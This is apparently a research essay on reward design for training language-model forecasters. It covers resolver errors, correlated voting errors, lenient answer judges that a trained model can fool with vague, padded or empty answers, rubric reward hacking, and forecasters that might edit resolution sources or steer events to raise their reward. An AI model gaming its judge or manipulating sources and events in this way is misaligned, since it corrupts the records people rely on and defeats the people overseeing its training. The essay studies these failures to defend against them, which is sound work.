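To illustrate the last habit, suppose a question is whether coal's share of US electricity will reach 16% in an official monthly report. If the report appears, the probability of Yes is 0.5. With probability 0.2, a government shutdown prevents the report and the resolver resolves the question as No. The best forecast is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the pipeline instead annulled the question whenever the report was missing, the best forecast would be 0.5.

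### When No is the default

Suppose a pipeline settles 1,500 questions, 250 of them about whether some agency will add an entry to a public register by a deadline. Agencies add the entry in 100 cases, but the resolver finds only 25 of them and defaults to No on the other 225 questions. If it makes no mistakes on the remaining 1,250, its overall error rate is 5%, about the same as FutureSearch's. But 75 of its 225 No verdicts on registers, or one in three, are wrong.

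As in the lawsuit example, training moves the forecaster from the true rate, 0.40, to 0.10 on each register question. Users who knew the error rates could convert the forecasts back to the true rate.

The distortion is harder to undo when news coverage varies. Say a little-known agency has an 80% chance of adding an entry, and the resolver would find that entry only 20% of the time. A prominent agency has a 30% chance, and the resolver would find its entry 95% of the time. The forecasts that score best are then 16% and 28.5%. The trained forecaster learns to predict press coverage along with the event, so it ranks the less likely event higher. No single correction to all its forecasts can restore the right order.

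The forecaster may not need to know the agencies. In Foresight Learning, the prompt contains news from before the cutoff. If that news contains little about an agency, later news probably will too, so sparse coverage in the prompt is a clue that the resolver will miss the event.

No published study seems to have shown a forecaster learning its resolver's errors, and Turtel and colleagues did not test for this. Their model's improvement on Metaculus questions is good evidence of real skill but weak evidence that the model did not learn such errors. They point out that Metaculus questions often concern more prominent events with broader coverage, and those are the events a resolver is least likely to miss. A forecaster could have learned to give obscure events probabilities that are too low and still have done well on the Metaculus questions.

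### Why more votes leave shared errors in place

Running several agents and taking the majority answer removes most errors that vary from run to run, but not errors the agents share. If each of three agents had an independent 5% chance of error on every question, the majority would be wrong only 0.7% of the time, but if all three always failed on the same 5% of questions, it would be wrong on 5%.

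On questions where a single agent is usually wrong, majority voting makes errors more common. If three agents each independently miss 75% of the new register entries, at least two of them will miss a given entry 84% of the time, and the forecaster's best report falls from 0.10 to about 0.06. It would be better to let one agent with a link to the entry outweigh two that found nothing. This would reduce the share of missed entries to 42%, though a single misreading could then produce a false Yes.

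Repeated runs of one model often make the same errors. In Wen and colleagues' experiment on disputed Polymarket contracts, Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs on 249 of the 259 contracts. Its majority answer differed from UMA's final ruling on 28 contracts. Because the runs disagreed on only ten contracts in total, the model must have contradicted the ruling in all three runs on at least 18 of those 28.

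FutureSearch's tiebreaker came from a different company, but it ran only when the Gemini agents disagreed. Kota's results suggest that this arrangement can miss many errors. The three models in that study were unanimous on 978 questions and wrong on about 114 of them. They split on 211, and the majority was wrong on about 89. More than half of the wrong verdicts were therefore unanimous and would not have gone to a tiebreaker.

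Voting among those three models helped little, even though they came from different companies. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote should have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right only 82.9%. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong in 77% of cases. All three models answered No, for example, when asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten search results mentioned it.

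Some shared errors had causes other than missing evidence. Another question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. All three models correctly calculated cuts of about $825 billion from their sources, but wrongly answered No because no source explicitly confirmed that a bill had become law. Kota presents these as examples and doesn't report how often the models answered No when the correct answer was Yes, so they don't show how common this error is.

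Models also share errors on general tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On a Yes/No question, two wrong models always give the same answer because there is only one wrong option.

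*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. As resolvers improve, they should make fewer errors, but a second model may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

### Programs that read a fixed source

FutureWorld avoids most of these judgements by using a separate program for each website to look up the result. If the site has published nothing, or the program cannot reliably match the data to the question, the system marks the question as unresolved, so missing data never becomes a No. As a result, Han and colleagues had to discard about a third of the questions, which risks introducing bias.

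UMA's bot uses both methods. UMA (2025) describes a router that sends questions on prices and sports to a component that writes a short script to fetch the figure from an exchange or a score service, and sends other questions to a web-search model. The bot can also answer "Too Early", an option that Kota's models and FutureSearch's agents lacked.

Accuracy on price questions depends heavily on the method. Kota's web-reading models, under the best voting method, were right on 66.1% of 59 cryptocurrency questions, and GPT-4o on 85.0% in Chainlink's test. UMA's bot reached 99.3% on sports and asset prices combined. These figures are not directly comparable because the question sets differ, but one of Kota's cases shows why the method matters. Asked whether the S&P 500 would rise above a certain level in 2025, the models received ten sources, all forecasts from 2023 and 2024. They answered No,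 although the index had passed the level, which a script could have checked with one table of closing values.

Programs also make mistakes, and they repeat them exactly. If a script reads the date in the wrong time zone, it may use the wrong day's temperature for every question about a city, and a forecaster can learn to predict that day's temperature instead. The bug is easy to correct once someone notices it, because the operators can rerun the fixed script on all the old questions.

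The bigger limitation is that programs can resolve only some kinds of questions. Regulatory and policy actions are the largest topic in FutureSearch's set, with 337 questions, and another 150 concern court cases and investigations. A pipeline could write a program to check a register such as OFAC's, which would turn one of the hardest questions for a web agent into a routine lookup. It could not do the same for a question about whether a congressional committee will formally announce an investigation. A forecaster trained only on questions that programs can resolve gets more reliable rewards but little practice on politics and law.

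UMA's bot also rejects an answer if Polymarket's price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite result, then tries again. This catches faulty data, but it also flags correct but surprising answers, and discarding those could bias a training pipeline. Suppose 100 events each have a 90% chance, 10 of them fail to happen, and the pipeline discards 5 of those 10 because the verdict looked suspicious. Of the 95 that remain, 94.7% resolve Yes, so the forecaster learns to be overconfident.

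## Lenient judges of free-text answers

A resolver that never sees the forecast makes the same mistakes whatever the forecaster writes. But an answer judge reads the forecaster's words, so the forecaster's phrasing can influence whether its answer counts as a match. This is true even in offline training, where the recorded answer is fixed. A pipeline with an answer judge therefore can't rely on Foresight Learning's defence against feedback loops.

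Pipelines use a model to judge free-text answers because simple text comparison fails too often. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting study that also uses a model to match answers, gives the example of a forecaster that writes "the FBI" or "F.B.I." when the recorded answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation." A program that compares strings would reject both, and looser rules also let wrong answers through. The judge has to accept different wordings of the same answer, but a forecaster can gain if the judge is too lenient.

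### What a match is worth

Let q now stand for the confidence the forecaster states in its answer, instead of the chance of a Yes verdict. OpenForesight pays

1 + 2q − q² if the judge accepts the answer, and −q² if it does not.

The 1 is for accuracy. Chandak and colleagues derive the rest from the multi-answer Brier score, which sums the squared errors over all possible answers. They treat the forecaster as giving probability q to its one guess and zero to everything else. A correct guess has an error of (1 − q)². A wrong guess has an error of q² for the guess, plus 1 for the true answer, which got no probability. Negating these errors and adding 1 gives 2q − q² for a correct guess and −q² for a wrong one, so a guess with zero confidence scores 0 either way.

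Let m be the probability that the judge accepts the answer. The expected reward is

m(1 + 2q − q²) − (1 − m)q² = m + m² − (q − m)².

The forecaster does best by stating a confidence q equal to m, the probability that the judge accepts its answer, and its average reward is then m + m². The formula therefore rewards honest confidence that the judge will accept the answer, which is the same as confidence that the answer is right only if the judge is accurate. The forecaster also chooses the answer, which determines m.

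Suppose the question is who will become Ukraine's prime minister, and the forecaster's best candidate has a 30% chance. Naming that candidate with a confidence of 0.3 scores 0.3 + 0.09 = 0.39 on average. If the judge would accept "a senior member of the current government" 60% of the time, giving that answer with a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96 on average, about two and a half times as much, although it is less informative. A calibration chart would not reveal the problem, because the forecaster's stated confidence matches the rate at which the judge accepts such answers.

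The judge doesn't have to be very lenient for the vague answer to earn more than the name. If the description fits the eventual winner 80% of the time, an acceptance rate m of 0.6 means that the judge accepts three out of four fitting descriptions. But the vague answer earns more once m passes 0.3, which only requires the judge to accept more than 37.5% of them.

Putting several names in one answer works the same way. With two candidates at 30% and 25%, a judge that accepts "one or the other" gives m = 0.55 and an expected reward of 0.85. Chandak and colleagues note that a forecaster should ideally report all its guesses, each with its own probability. The forecaster could then list the second candidate separately, but it would still have an incentive to combine the two. Under the Brier part of the reward, two separate entries score 0.3² + 0.25² = 0.15 on average, while one combined entry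 scores 0.55² = 0.30. Merging possibilities always raises this score, so the pipeline depends on the judge to reject imprecise answers.

A third method is persuasive padding, in which the forecaster adds text meant to convince the judge, such as a claim that parliament has already confirmed the candidate. This raises m without making the answer more likely to be right.

### When the forecaster answers "Unknown"

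Chandak and colleagues also trained a model on the Brier part of the reward alone, without the point for accuracy. It answered "Unknown" with a confidence near zero in about 40% of samples, compared with about 4% for the model trained on the combined reward.

The forecaster answered "Unknown" because of the Brier part, not because of a judging error. Even a perfect judge would reject "Unknown", since it matches no recorded answer. The Brier part gives at most m² on average to a guess with probability m of being right. A guess with a 5% chance therefore scores at most 0.0025, hardly more than the zero for "Unknown", and it loses on average if the forecaster states a confidence above 10%. Once every attempt at a question says "Unknown" with zero confidence, learning on that question stops, as it does when every attempt copies a leaked answer.

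Adding the point for accuracy raises the value of the 5% guess to 0.0525, and the guess still beats "Unknown" until its stated confidence reaches about 28%. In the experiment, the combined reward produced higher accuracy than the Brier part alone and an equally good Brier score. But the extra point also strengthens the incentive to be vague. In the Ukrainian example, it raises the vague answer's advantage over the name from 0.27 to 0.57.

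### Models that learned to fool a judge

No published forecasting study seems to report a model that learned to exploit its answer judge. The evidence comes from mathematics, science and medicine.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an accidental failure in a training run where the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer. The model being trained shortened its responses to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments) and eventually wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept accepting.

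The team then gave ten empty responses of this kind, such as a blank space or a colon, to ten existing judges on five sets of questions. On the set most like forecasting, which contains factual and common-sense questions from many subjects, LLaMA3-70B accepted the empty responses 66.2% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51.4%, GPT-4o 10.4% and Claude 4 0.7%. Rates were often higher in mathematics, where Claude 4 accepted 25.6% of the empty responses on one set.

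These tests measure what a judge accepts, but whether a model learns a trick also depends on how often the model tries it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this second factor in *Which Loopholes Get Found*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using GRPO with a judge as the only source of reward. Before training, only 19 of the model's 174,760 sampled responses showed any of 14 known tricks, so they first fine-tuned the model to produce each trick at a chosen rate, between 0.3% and 4% of the examples.

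A trick took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest "exposure", which is the rate at which the model produced it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. It was the trick the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. No trick took hold within 300 training steps in the three control runs without seeding, so a judge with known flaws can be safe for a model that never produces the tricks that exploit them.

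That is less reassuring for forecasting, because a language model is much more likely to write a vague answer than a lone bracket. Lyu and colleagues measured exposure per training step of 256 responses, and in the main runs no trick with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. If a forecaster gave vague answers in 2% of its attempts and the judge wrongly accepted half of them, the exposure would be 2.56. Both rates are invented, though neither is extreme, and the threshold may differ for other models.

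Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, of which the untrained model solved about 17%. When most attempts at a problem fail, an accepted trick may be the only success in its group, so GRPO gives it about 2.6 times the advantage it gets on easy problems. Forecasting questions resemble the hard problems, since OpenForesight's trained model was right on only 33% of its test questions. OpenForesight omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but without that step the ratio for a simple pass/fail reward at the same acceptance rates would still be about 2.2.

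In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment closest to the case of the vague answer about Ukraine. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer medical and science questions, and a grader rewarded it for each criterion it met in a rubric written for that question. Every 25 training steps, they counted the criteria that the grader had newly credited but that three stronger models unanimously rejected.

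With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The weaker grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. In about 29% of cases, the grader accepted a related concept instead of the right one, or text that was only on the right topic. A judge that accepts "a senior member of the current government" makes the same mistake. These rates probably don't carry over, because a grader has many more chances to be generous with a long medical answer than with a two-word name.

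| Way to exploit the judge | Example in forecasting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Broader category | A region instead of a country | Not reported in forecasting; Mahmoud and colleagues found graders crediting similar imprecision in medicine and science |
| Several names in one answer | Two candidates joined by "or" | Possible, but not reported in forecasting or tested in these experiments |
| Persuasive padding | A name, followed by a claim that officials have confirmed it | Not reported in forecasting; Lyu and colleagues saw bare claims of correctness take over in mathematics, after seeding |
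| Empty text | "Thought process:" | Not reported in forecasting; Zhao and colleagues saw it arise without seeding in a run with reference answers |

### OpenForesight's safeguards

As precautions, Chandak and colleagues prompt the forecaster to answer in a few words, use software to extract the answer from the response, and instruct the training judge, Qwen3-4B, to match strictly. The choice of questions also helps, because about 45% of the answers are people's names, which leave little room for a half-right answer. Another 20% are places, which can be vaguer.

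For evaluation they switched to a different judge, Llama-4-Scout, to make sure that the model had not merely learned the first judge's biases. The two judges agreed on about 97% of answers. The team also checked answers to 207 validation questions by hand and found at least 95% of the grades correct.

The hand check covered answers from both the original and the trained model, so it would probably have revealed large-scale exploitation. The trained model's printed answers are also specific even when its confidence is low, which suggests that it had not learned to be vague. For example, when asked what name the new Pope would take, it answered "Pius" with a confidence of 0.1, and the Pope chose Leo XIV.

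The check does not rule out a smaller problem. The reported scores on the 207 questions imply that accuracy rose from about 36% to 43% with training. An error rate of up to 5% is not much smaller than that gain, so it matters whether the judges' mistakes were mostly wrong acceptances and whether these became more common after training. Chandak and colleagues do not report either. Accuracy rose most on questions beginning with "what", from 14.7% to 29.3%, and the answers to these can often be worded in many ways. But there are only 25 such questions, and the model may simply have become better at them.

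A judge's agreement with human graders on ordinary answers is also weak evidence of how it will grade unusual ones. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with human graders was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, yet it accepted more than half of the empty responses. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge that was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers with the model it had been built from, which was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the model being trained exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. If OpenForesight's forecaster rarely gives two names at once, a sample of its answers shows almost nothing about how Qwen3-4B would grade such answers, or about what would happen in a longer run or with a model that produces more unusual answers.

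A second judge has a similar limit, because it reveals a trick only if the trick doesn't fool it too. Many of the judges that Zhao and colleagues tested, from several companies, accepted the same empty openers. The trend in the gap between two judges is more informative than a single agreement figure. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores each response with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and treats a widening gap as the sign of gaming. A judge that is always somewhat too generous by the same amount does not widen the gap, so this check does not flag it.

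### Making an answer judge harder to fool

The most direct test is to attack the judge before training starts. Operators could take a few hundred recorded answers, write a broader version, a two-name version and a padded version of each, and measure how often the judge accepts them. They could then measure how often the untrained forecaster produces such answers. Multiplying the two rates gives the exposure, which predicted the first exploit in every affected main run by Lyu and colleagues. This method covers only tricks that someone has thought to test, and it predicts only the first one to take over. In two runs, the team blocked the trick that had previously taken over, and another took over only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

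Retraining the judge on bad answers can close a whole class of loopholes. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted only 0.1% of the empty responses on average, even though it had not trained on any of the test phrases, and its agreement with human graders was 0.90. For forecasting, the bad examples would have to be near misses, such as naming the right country when the question asks for a city. These are harder to label because how much detail an answer needs depends on the question.

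Some simpler measures helped less reliably. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five votes lowered the average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked better. It reduced Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 51.4% to 4.9% on the factual and common-sense questions, though only from 62.3% to 50.1% on another general set. Omitting the question would suit most of OpenForesight's answers, because a judge can tell that "Svyrydenko" and "Yulia Svyrydenko" are the same person without reading it.

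A program can also apply simple rules first, rejecting any answer that is longer than a few words or contains "or", accepting exact matches and listed aliases, and sending only the rest to the judge. These rules will sometimes reject a correct answer, such as the name of an organisation that contains "or". In training, an occasional wrong rejection does less harm than a loophole, because the forecaster can usually avoid the rejection by writing the answer in the standard form.

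An experiment on forecasting itself would be more useful than any of these comparisons. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a grader known biases to see when a model starts to exploit them. The same method would work with a forecasting judge designed to accept broad categories as answers.

### Rewarding the reasoning instead of the result

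In the pipelines described so far, a judge checks only whether the answer matches. A grader can also score the forecaster's reasoning, which gives the forecaster's wording much more influence over the reward.

The reasons to do this are that outcomes arrive slowly and are noisy. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 research attempts by advanced agents on 30 open Polymarket questions. Attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without. In science, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers credited to various leading models came from invalid shortcuts, such as guessing an answer and checking only that it fits.

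In forecasting, noisy outcomes are a weaker reason to score reasoning than delayed outcomes are. Luck evens out over many questions, so it mostly slows training, as random resolver errors do. And a crude shortcut that keeps predicting events correctly, on questions that don't give the answer away, is a good forecasting method. Delay matters more because a reasoning score is available immediately, even for an event years away.

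Chai and colleagues divide the forecaster's research into segments, each ending in a written summary of its current beliefs or in the final forecast. The grader, GLM-5.2, scores every segment on the choice of searches, the treatment of evidence, the inferences, the support for the probability and the accuracy of the summary. Each heading has three criteria worth 0, 1 or 2 points, and the total is scaled to between 0 and 1. A segment with a serious fault, such as an invented fact or a leaked outcome, gets −1 instead. The reward does not depend on the outcome, so a resolver's errors cannot distort it.

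The forecasts improved when the team tested them against real outcomes. Before this stage of training, the model had a Brier score of 0.192 on ForecastBench, a public benchmark, and 0.162 on a set of recent Polymarket questions. Training with the PPO algorithm lowered these scores to 0.151 and 0.147. GRPO lowered them less, to 0.176 and 0.160. The question sets are small (229 and 126 questions), but the gains cannot come from gaming the grader, because the test did not use it.

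The reward can still be gamed. The final probability affects it only through the grader's opinion of how well the text supports that probability, so forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 with equally rated justifications earn the same reward, whichever is closer to the truth. A paragraph about rival scenarios could earn an extra point on one criterion, adding 1/30 (about 0.033) to the reward, even if it had no effect on the forecast.

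Inventing evidence is a worse bet. Suppose an honest segment scores 0.7 and an invented fact would raise it to 0.8. If the grader catches the invention, the score falls to −1, so inventing raises the expected score only if the grader catches fewer than about 6% of cases. Graders of reasoning are far from perfect, but they probably catch more than that. Ren and colleagues' panel of models detected 61% of the shortcuts that human experts had confirmed. However, the models that took those shortcuts had not been trained against the panel, and the detection rate could be lower for a forecaster that had.

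Chai and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, scoring each segment gives the same average update as scoring the final result, with less noise. The proof assumes each segment's score is calibrated, meaning that it equals the expected final reward given the research so far. Gaming the grader breaks this assumption because it raises a segment's score without raising the expected final reward.

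Stricter grading does not necessarily solve the problem, because a rubric may leave out part of what matters. In the medical run with the stronger grader, Mahmoud and colleagues used three leading models to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The trained model's answers won on 85.8% of prompts when the comparison used the rubric, but the original's won on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete than the original's, but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

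The forecasting rubric is better protected because it penalizes unsupported changes in probability and repeated evidence. But the models Chai and colleagues trained also wrote longer reasoning, and it is unclear how much the extra text contributed to their better forecasts. Xu and colleagues add that a coherent explanation may not reflect how an agent reached its conclusion, and that this mismatch is especially hard to detect before the outcome is known. A grader could therefore reward a convincing explanation of a forecast that the agent reached in some other way.

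A pipeline could combine the two rewards by adding a Brier term once each question resolves, so that a bad forecast lowers the reward however well the forecaster argues for it. The two terms would need careful weighting. If they counted equally, a writing style that earned one extra rubric point would raise the expected reward even if it moved the forecast 0.18 away from the true probability, because the expected Brier penalty of 0.18² is just under the 0.033 gained from the rubric.

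## Resolution sources the forecaster can affect

A forecaster has some control over how an answer judge grades it, because the judge reads what the forecaster writes. The forecaster may have much more control if it can act on the internet or if others read its forecasts. It could then change the web page used to resolve the question, or even the event being forecast.

### Three ways to change a verdict

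A forecaster can change how a question resolves without changing the event, for example by editing the page that the resolver reads or planting a false news report. The forecaster then gains by making the record wrong.

The forecaster can also change the event itself. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, point out that a company's internal prediction market on a product release may give someone a reason to sabotage the release, and a market on a terrorist attack may encourage one. In such cases the forecast and the resolution are both correct, so the manipulation is hard to distinguish from skill. But the forecaster earns more reward by making the event easier to predict, without getting better at predicting events it cannot control.

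Finally, a published forecast can change a verdict without any further action by the forecaster. If depositors read that a bank will probably fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A forecast can also influence the resolver directly. If a news site reports that a model gives a 95% chance of a new sanctions listing, a resolver that relies on search snippets may count the article as evidence that the listing happened.

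### Bettors who targeted the source

People with money on prediction markets appear to have already tried to change the records used to resolve them. In November 2025, Polymarket ran a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the 15th. Under the rules, available in Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15*, a particular intersection counted as captured if any part of it appeared in red on a map by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. Losing control later would not reverse the result, so a brief change to the map was enough.

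404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that on 15 November the map showed a Russian advance on the town, the bet resolved, and the advance then disappeared from the map. The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that someone made an unauthorised edit and that the institute removed it before work began on the 16th. The statement does not identify the editor or give a motive, and Responsible Statecraft notes that it does not mention betting. The edit is therefore certain, but only the timing links it to the bet. The timing is also unclear, because 404 Media puts the advance on the map by 10:48 UTC on the 15th, while the institute dates the edit to the following night in US Eastern time.

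A Polymarket trader made thousands of dollars from an unusual temperature spike at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris in April 2026, and French police began investigating possible tampering with the measuring device (Michigan Public, *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet*, 2026). The national weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint for tampering (Insurance Journal, *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets*, 2026). These reports do not establish that anyone tampered with it. The case is relevant to FutureWorld, whose sample question about the highest temperature in Dallas has the same form. A program that looks up the published maximum would record a false spike as correct, and a daily maximum is especially vulnerable because one high reading can determine it.

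In the clearest case of pressure on a source, bettors tried to get a journalist to change a report. Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, describes writing a routine report that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh on 10 March. Bettors had wagered more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and the rules excluded intercepted missiles. People who had bet on No asked Fabian to report instead that only fragments of an intercepted missile had fallen. Someone circulated a forged email in which Fabian appeared to agree. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian, and an anonymous sender made death threats. Fabian refused and went to the police, and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved.

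The pressure began after the missile had landed, when bettors could no longer change the event but could still hope to change the record that would settle the market.

### When training would reinforce influence

No published forecasting project seems to have reported a model that interfered with a source to raise its reward. For training to reinforce such behaviour, four conditions must hold:

- The verdict must still be open when the forecaster acts. This usually means that the event is open too, although the Beit Shemesh case shows that a record can remain open after the event.
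- The forecaster's actions or words must be able to reach the source, or the people who affect the event.
- The resolver must trust the source. If the forecaster has changed the event itself, an accurate resolver will reward the change.
- The reward must return to the attempt that acted, so that training makes the action more common.

| Pipeline | Verdict still open | Forecaster can reach the source | Resolver trusts the source | Reward returns to the attempt |
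|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenForesight | No | No | Yes, the article | Yes |
| Foresight Learning | No | No | Yes, later news and archives | Yes |
| FutureWorld | Yes, for about a day | No, search only | Yes, one website per question | Yes |
| The same live loop with posting or editing tools (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Foresight Learning and OpenForesight rule out all three kinds of influence because their verdicts were fixed before training. This would hold even if the forecaster had full web access, since editing a news article in 2026 does not change an answer already stored in the training set. The protection applies only to offline training. Turtel and colleagues say they are exploring feedback loops after deployment. In a live loop, the design alone would no longer support their argument that the resolver's errors cannot depend on the forecaster's behavior.

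FutureWorld meets three of the four conditions. Its updates cover the model's search queries, so training would reinforce a query that influenced the result. But the forecaster's only tool is what Han and colleagues call a lightweight Google-search interface, which cannot post, edit or send messages. The system also does not need to publish the forecasts.

The choice of a search tool, rather than the reward, makes influence through FutureWorld's training loop very unlikely. If an operator replaced that tool with a full browser to improve the model's research, all four conditions could hold without any change to the scoring.

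### Why a proper score rewards influence

A forecaster that honestly reports q, the chance of a Yes verdict, has an expected Brier loss of q(1 − q), so it gains by making the verdict more certain. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.95 reduces this loss from 0.25 to 0.0475 and improves the expected log score from −0.69 to −0.20.

Lowering q to 0.05 would bring the same gain, so the forecaster benefits from moving q in whichever direction is easier. Sabotaging a product release is probably easier than making it happen.

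*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces the exclusion of such cases to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which states the assumption that neither the forecaster nor its client can influence the event.

Switching to another strictly proper score does not remove the problem. Under every such score, an honest forecaster's expected reward is a strictly convex function of the event's probability, so its graph curves upwards and cannot be flat. Some probabilities therefore always earn a higher expected reward than others, and the designer's choice of score only determines which ones.

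For example, a pipeline could use the negative Brier score and add one point whenever the verdict is Yes. The extra point does not depend on the forecast, so honesty remains optimal, but the best expected reward is now q². Raising q from 0.5 to 0.95 increases the reward from 0.25 to 0.90, while lowering it to 0.05 reduces the reward to almost zero. The forecaster no longer has a reason to prevent the event, but it has a stronger reason to cause it. That may suit a company that wants its product released, but for a question about a terrorist attack, the pipeline would have to add the point when the verdict is No.

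Shi and colleagues characterise all the proper scores that avoid rewarding actions against the client's interests. They also find that, with n forecasters, this protection can multiply the required payments by a factor proportional to n. Reward points in training cost nothing, but the operators would have to decide which outcome they prefer for each of thousands of questions. GRPO would also cancel the bonus in the example, because every attempt at a question receives the same extra point after a Yes, and subtracting the group's average removes it.

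### Forecasts that affect what they predict

Forecasts can affect events even when nobody intends them to. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges them more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative and distinguishes two senses in which a model can be good at making them.

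A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own predictions produce. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when every model is scored on the data that model's own predictions would produce, so a model can be optimal partly because its predictions make the data easier to predict.

One of their examples is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For instance, the chance of heads could be 0.70 plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. A forecast of 0.70 then moves the chance to 0.72, and a forecast of 0.72 moves it to 0.722. Repeated corrections settle at a stable forecast of about 0.7222, where the forecast and the chance agree.

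The forecast with the lowest Brier loss is 0.75, although the chance of heads is then only 0.725. The overstatement adds 0.025² = 0.0006 to the loss, but it also makes the coin slightly more predictable, so the total loss falls from 0.2006 to 0.2000.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also called *Performative Prediction*, call these two mechanisms learning and steering. Good predictions alone do not show which mechanism produced them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that shape the data, yet their predictions are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, meaning no efficient test can tell them apart.

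Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study the problem for forecasts like those in training pipelines. They count a forecast as honest if it equals the event's probability after the forecast is announced, and they call such a forecast a fixed point because announcing it does not move the probability away from it.

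Their main example is a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If p is the published chance, their formula for the actual chance is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Three forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, are honest because the last term is zero at each. Under the Brier score, 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected loss, 0.09. Even a forecaster limited to honest reports would therefore have no reason to prefer the one under which the bank probably survives.

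The result is worse without that limit, because the AI gets its best available score by announcing that a bank run is certain. The formula then gives a 94.6% chance of a run, so the expected loss is only 0.054. This forecast is inaccurate and probably causes a run, even though an accurate forecast of 10% was possible.

The incentive can distort a forecast more when the forecast affects the event more strongly. For yes/no questions under the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring forecast differs from the true chance by at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from one half. If raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the chance by one point, the error is at most five points. For most questions in a training set, such as those about tomorrow's temperature, a published forecast has no effect on the outcome and the error is zero.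 The error can be larger for a widely read forecast about a bank or an election, which may affect the outcome.

For yes/no questions, a designer can construct scores that keep the error as small as desired. These scores grow exponentially, so they penalize mistakes at some probabilities far more than the same mistakes at others. A model trained on one might learn to forecast accurately when the probability is near two thirds but barely learn to do so when it is near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small if the designer knows only a limit on how strongly forecasts influence events. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a simpler class of scores that discourages manipulation, in a model that adds audits.

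Oesterheld and colleagues also suggest a training algorithm that holds the event's probability fixed while it improves the forecast, then updates the probability and repeats. Under suitable conditions this leads to an honest forecast, and the forecaster gets no credit for choosing a more predictable event. But the procedure does not favour good outcomes. In the bank example, it could settle at 0.1 or at 0.9, depending on where it started.

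### One acting attempt among four

GRPO compares several attempts at the same question, and all of them receive the same verdict. Suppose a live forecaster with editing tools makes four attempts at a question with even odds. One attempt edits the source, raising the chance of a Yes verdict to 0.95, and forecasts 0.95. The other three forecast 0.5. If the verdict is Yes, the rewards are −0.0025 for the first attempt and −0.25 for each of the others. The average is −0.188, so the first attempt gets an advantage of about +0.19 and the others about −0.06 each.

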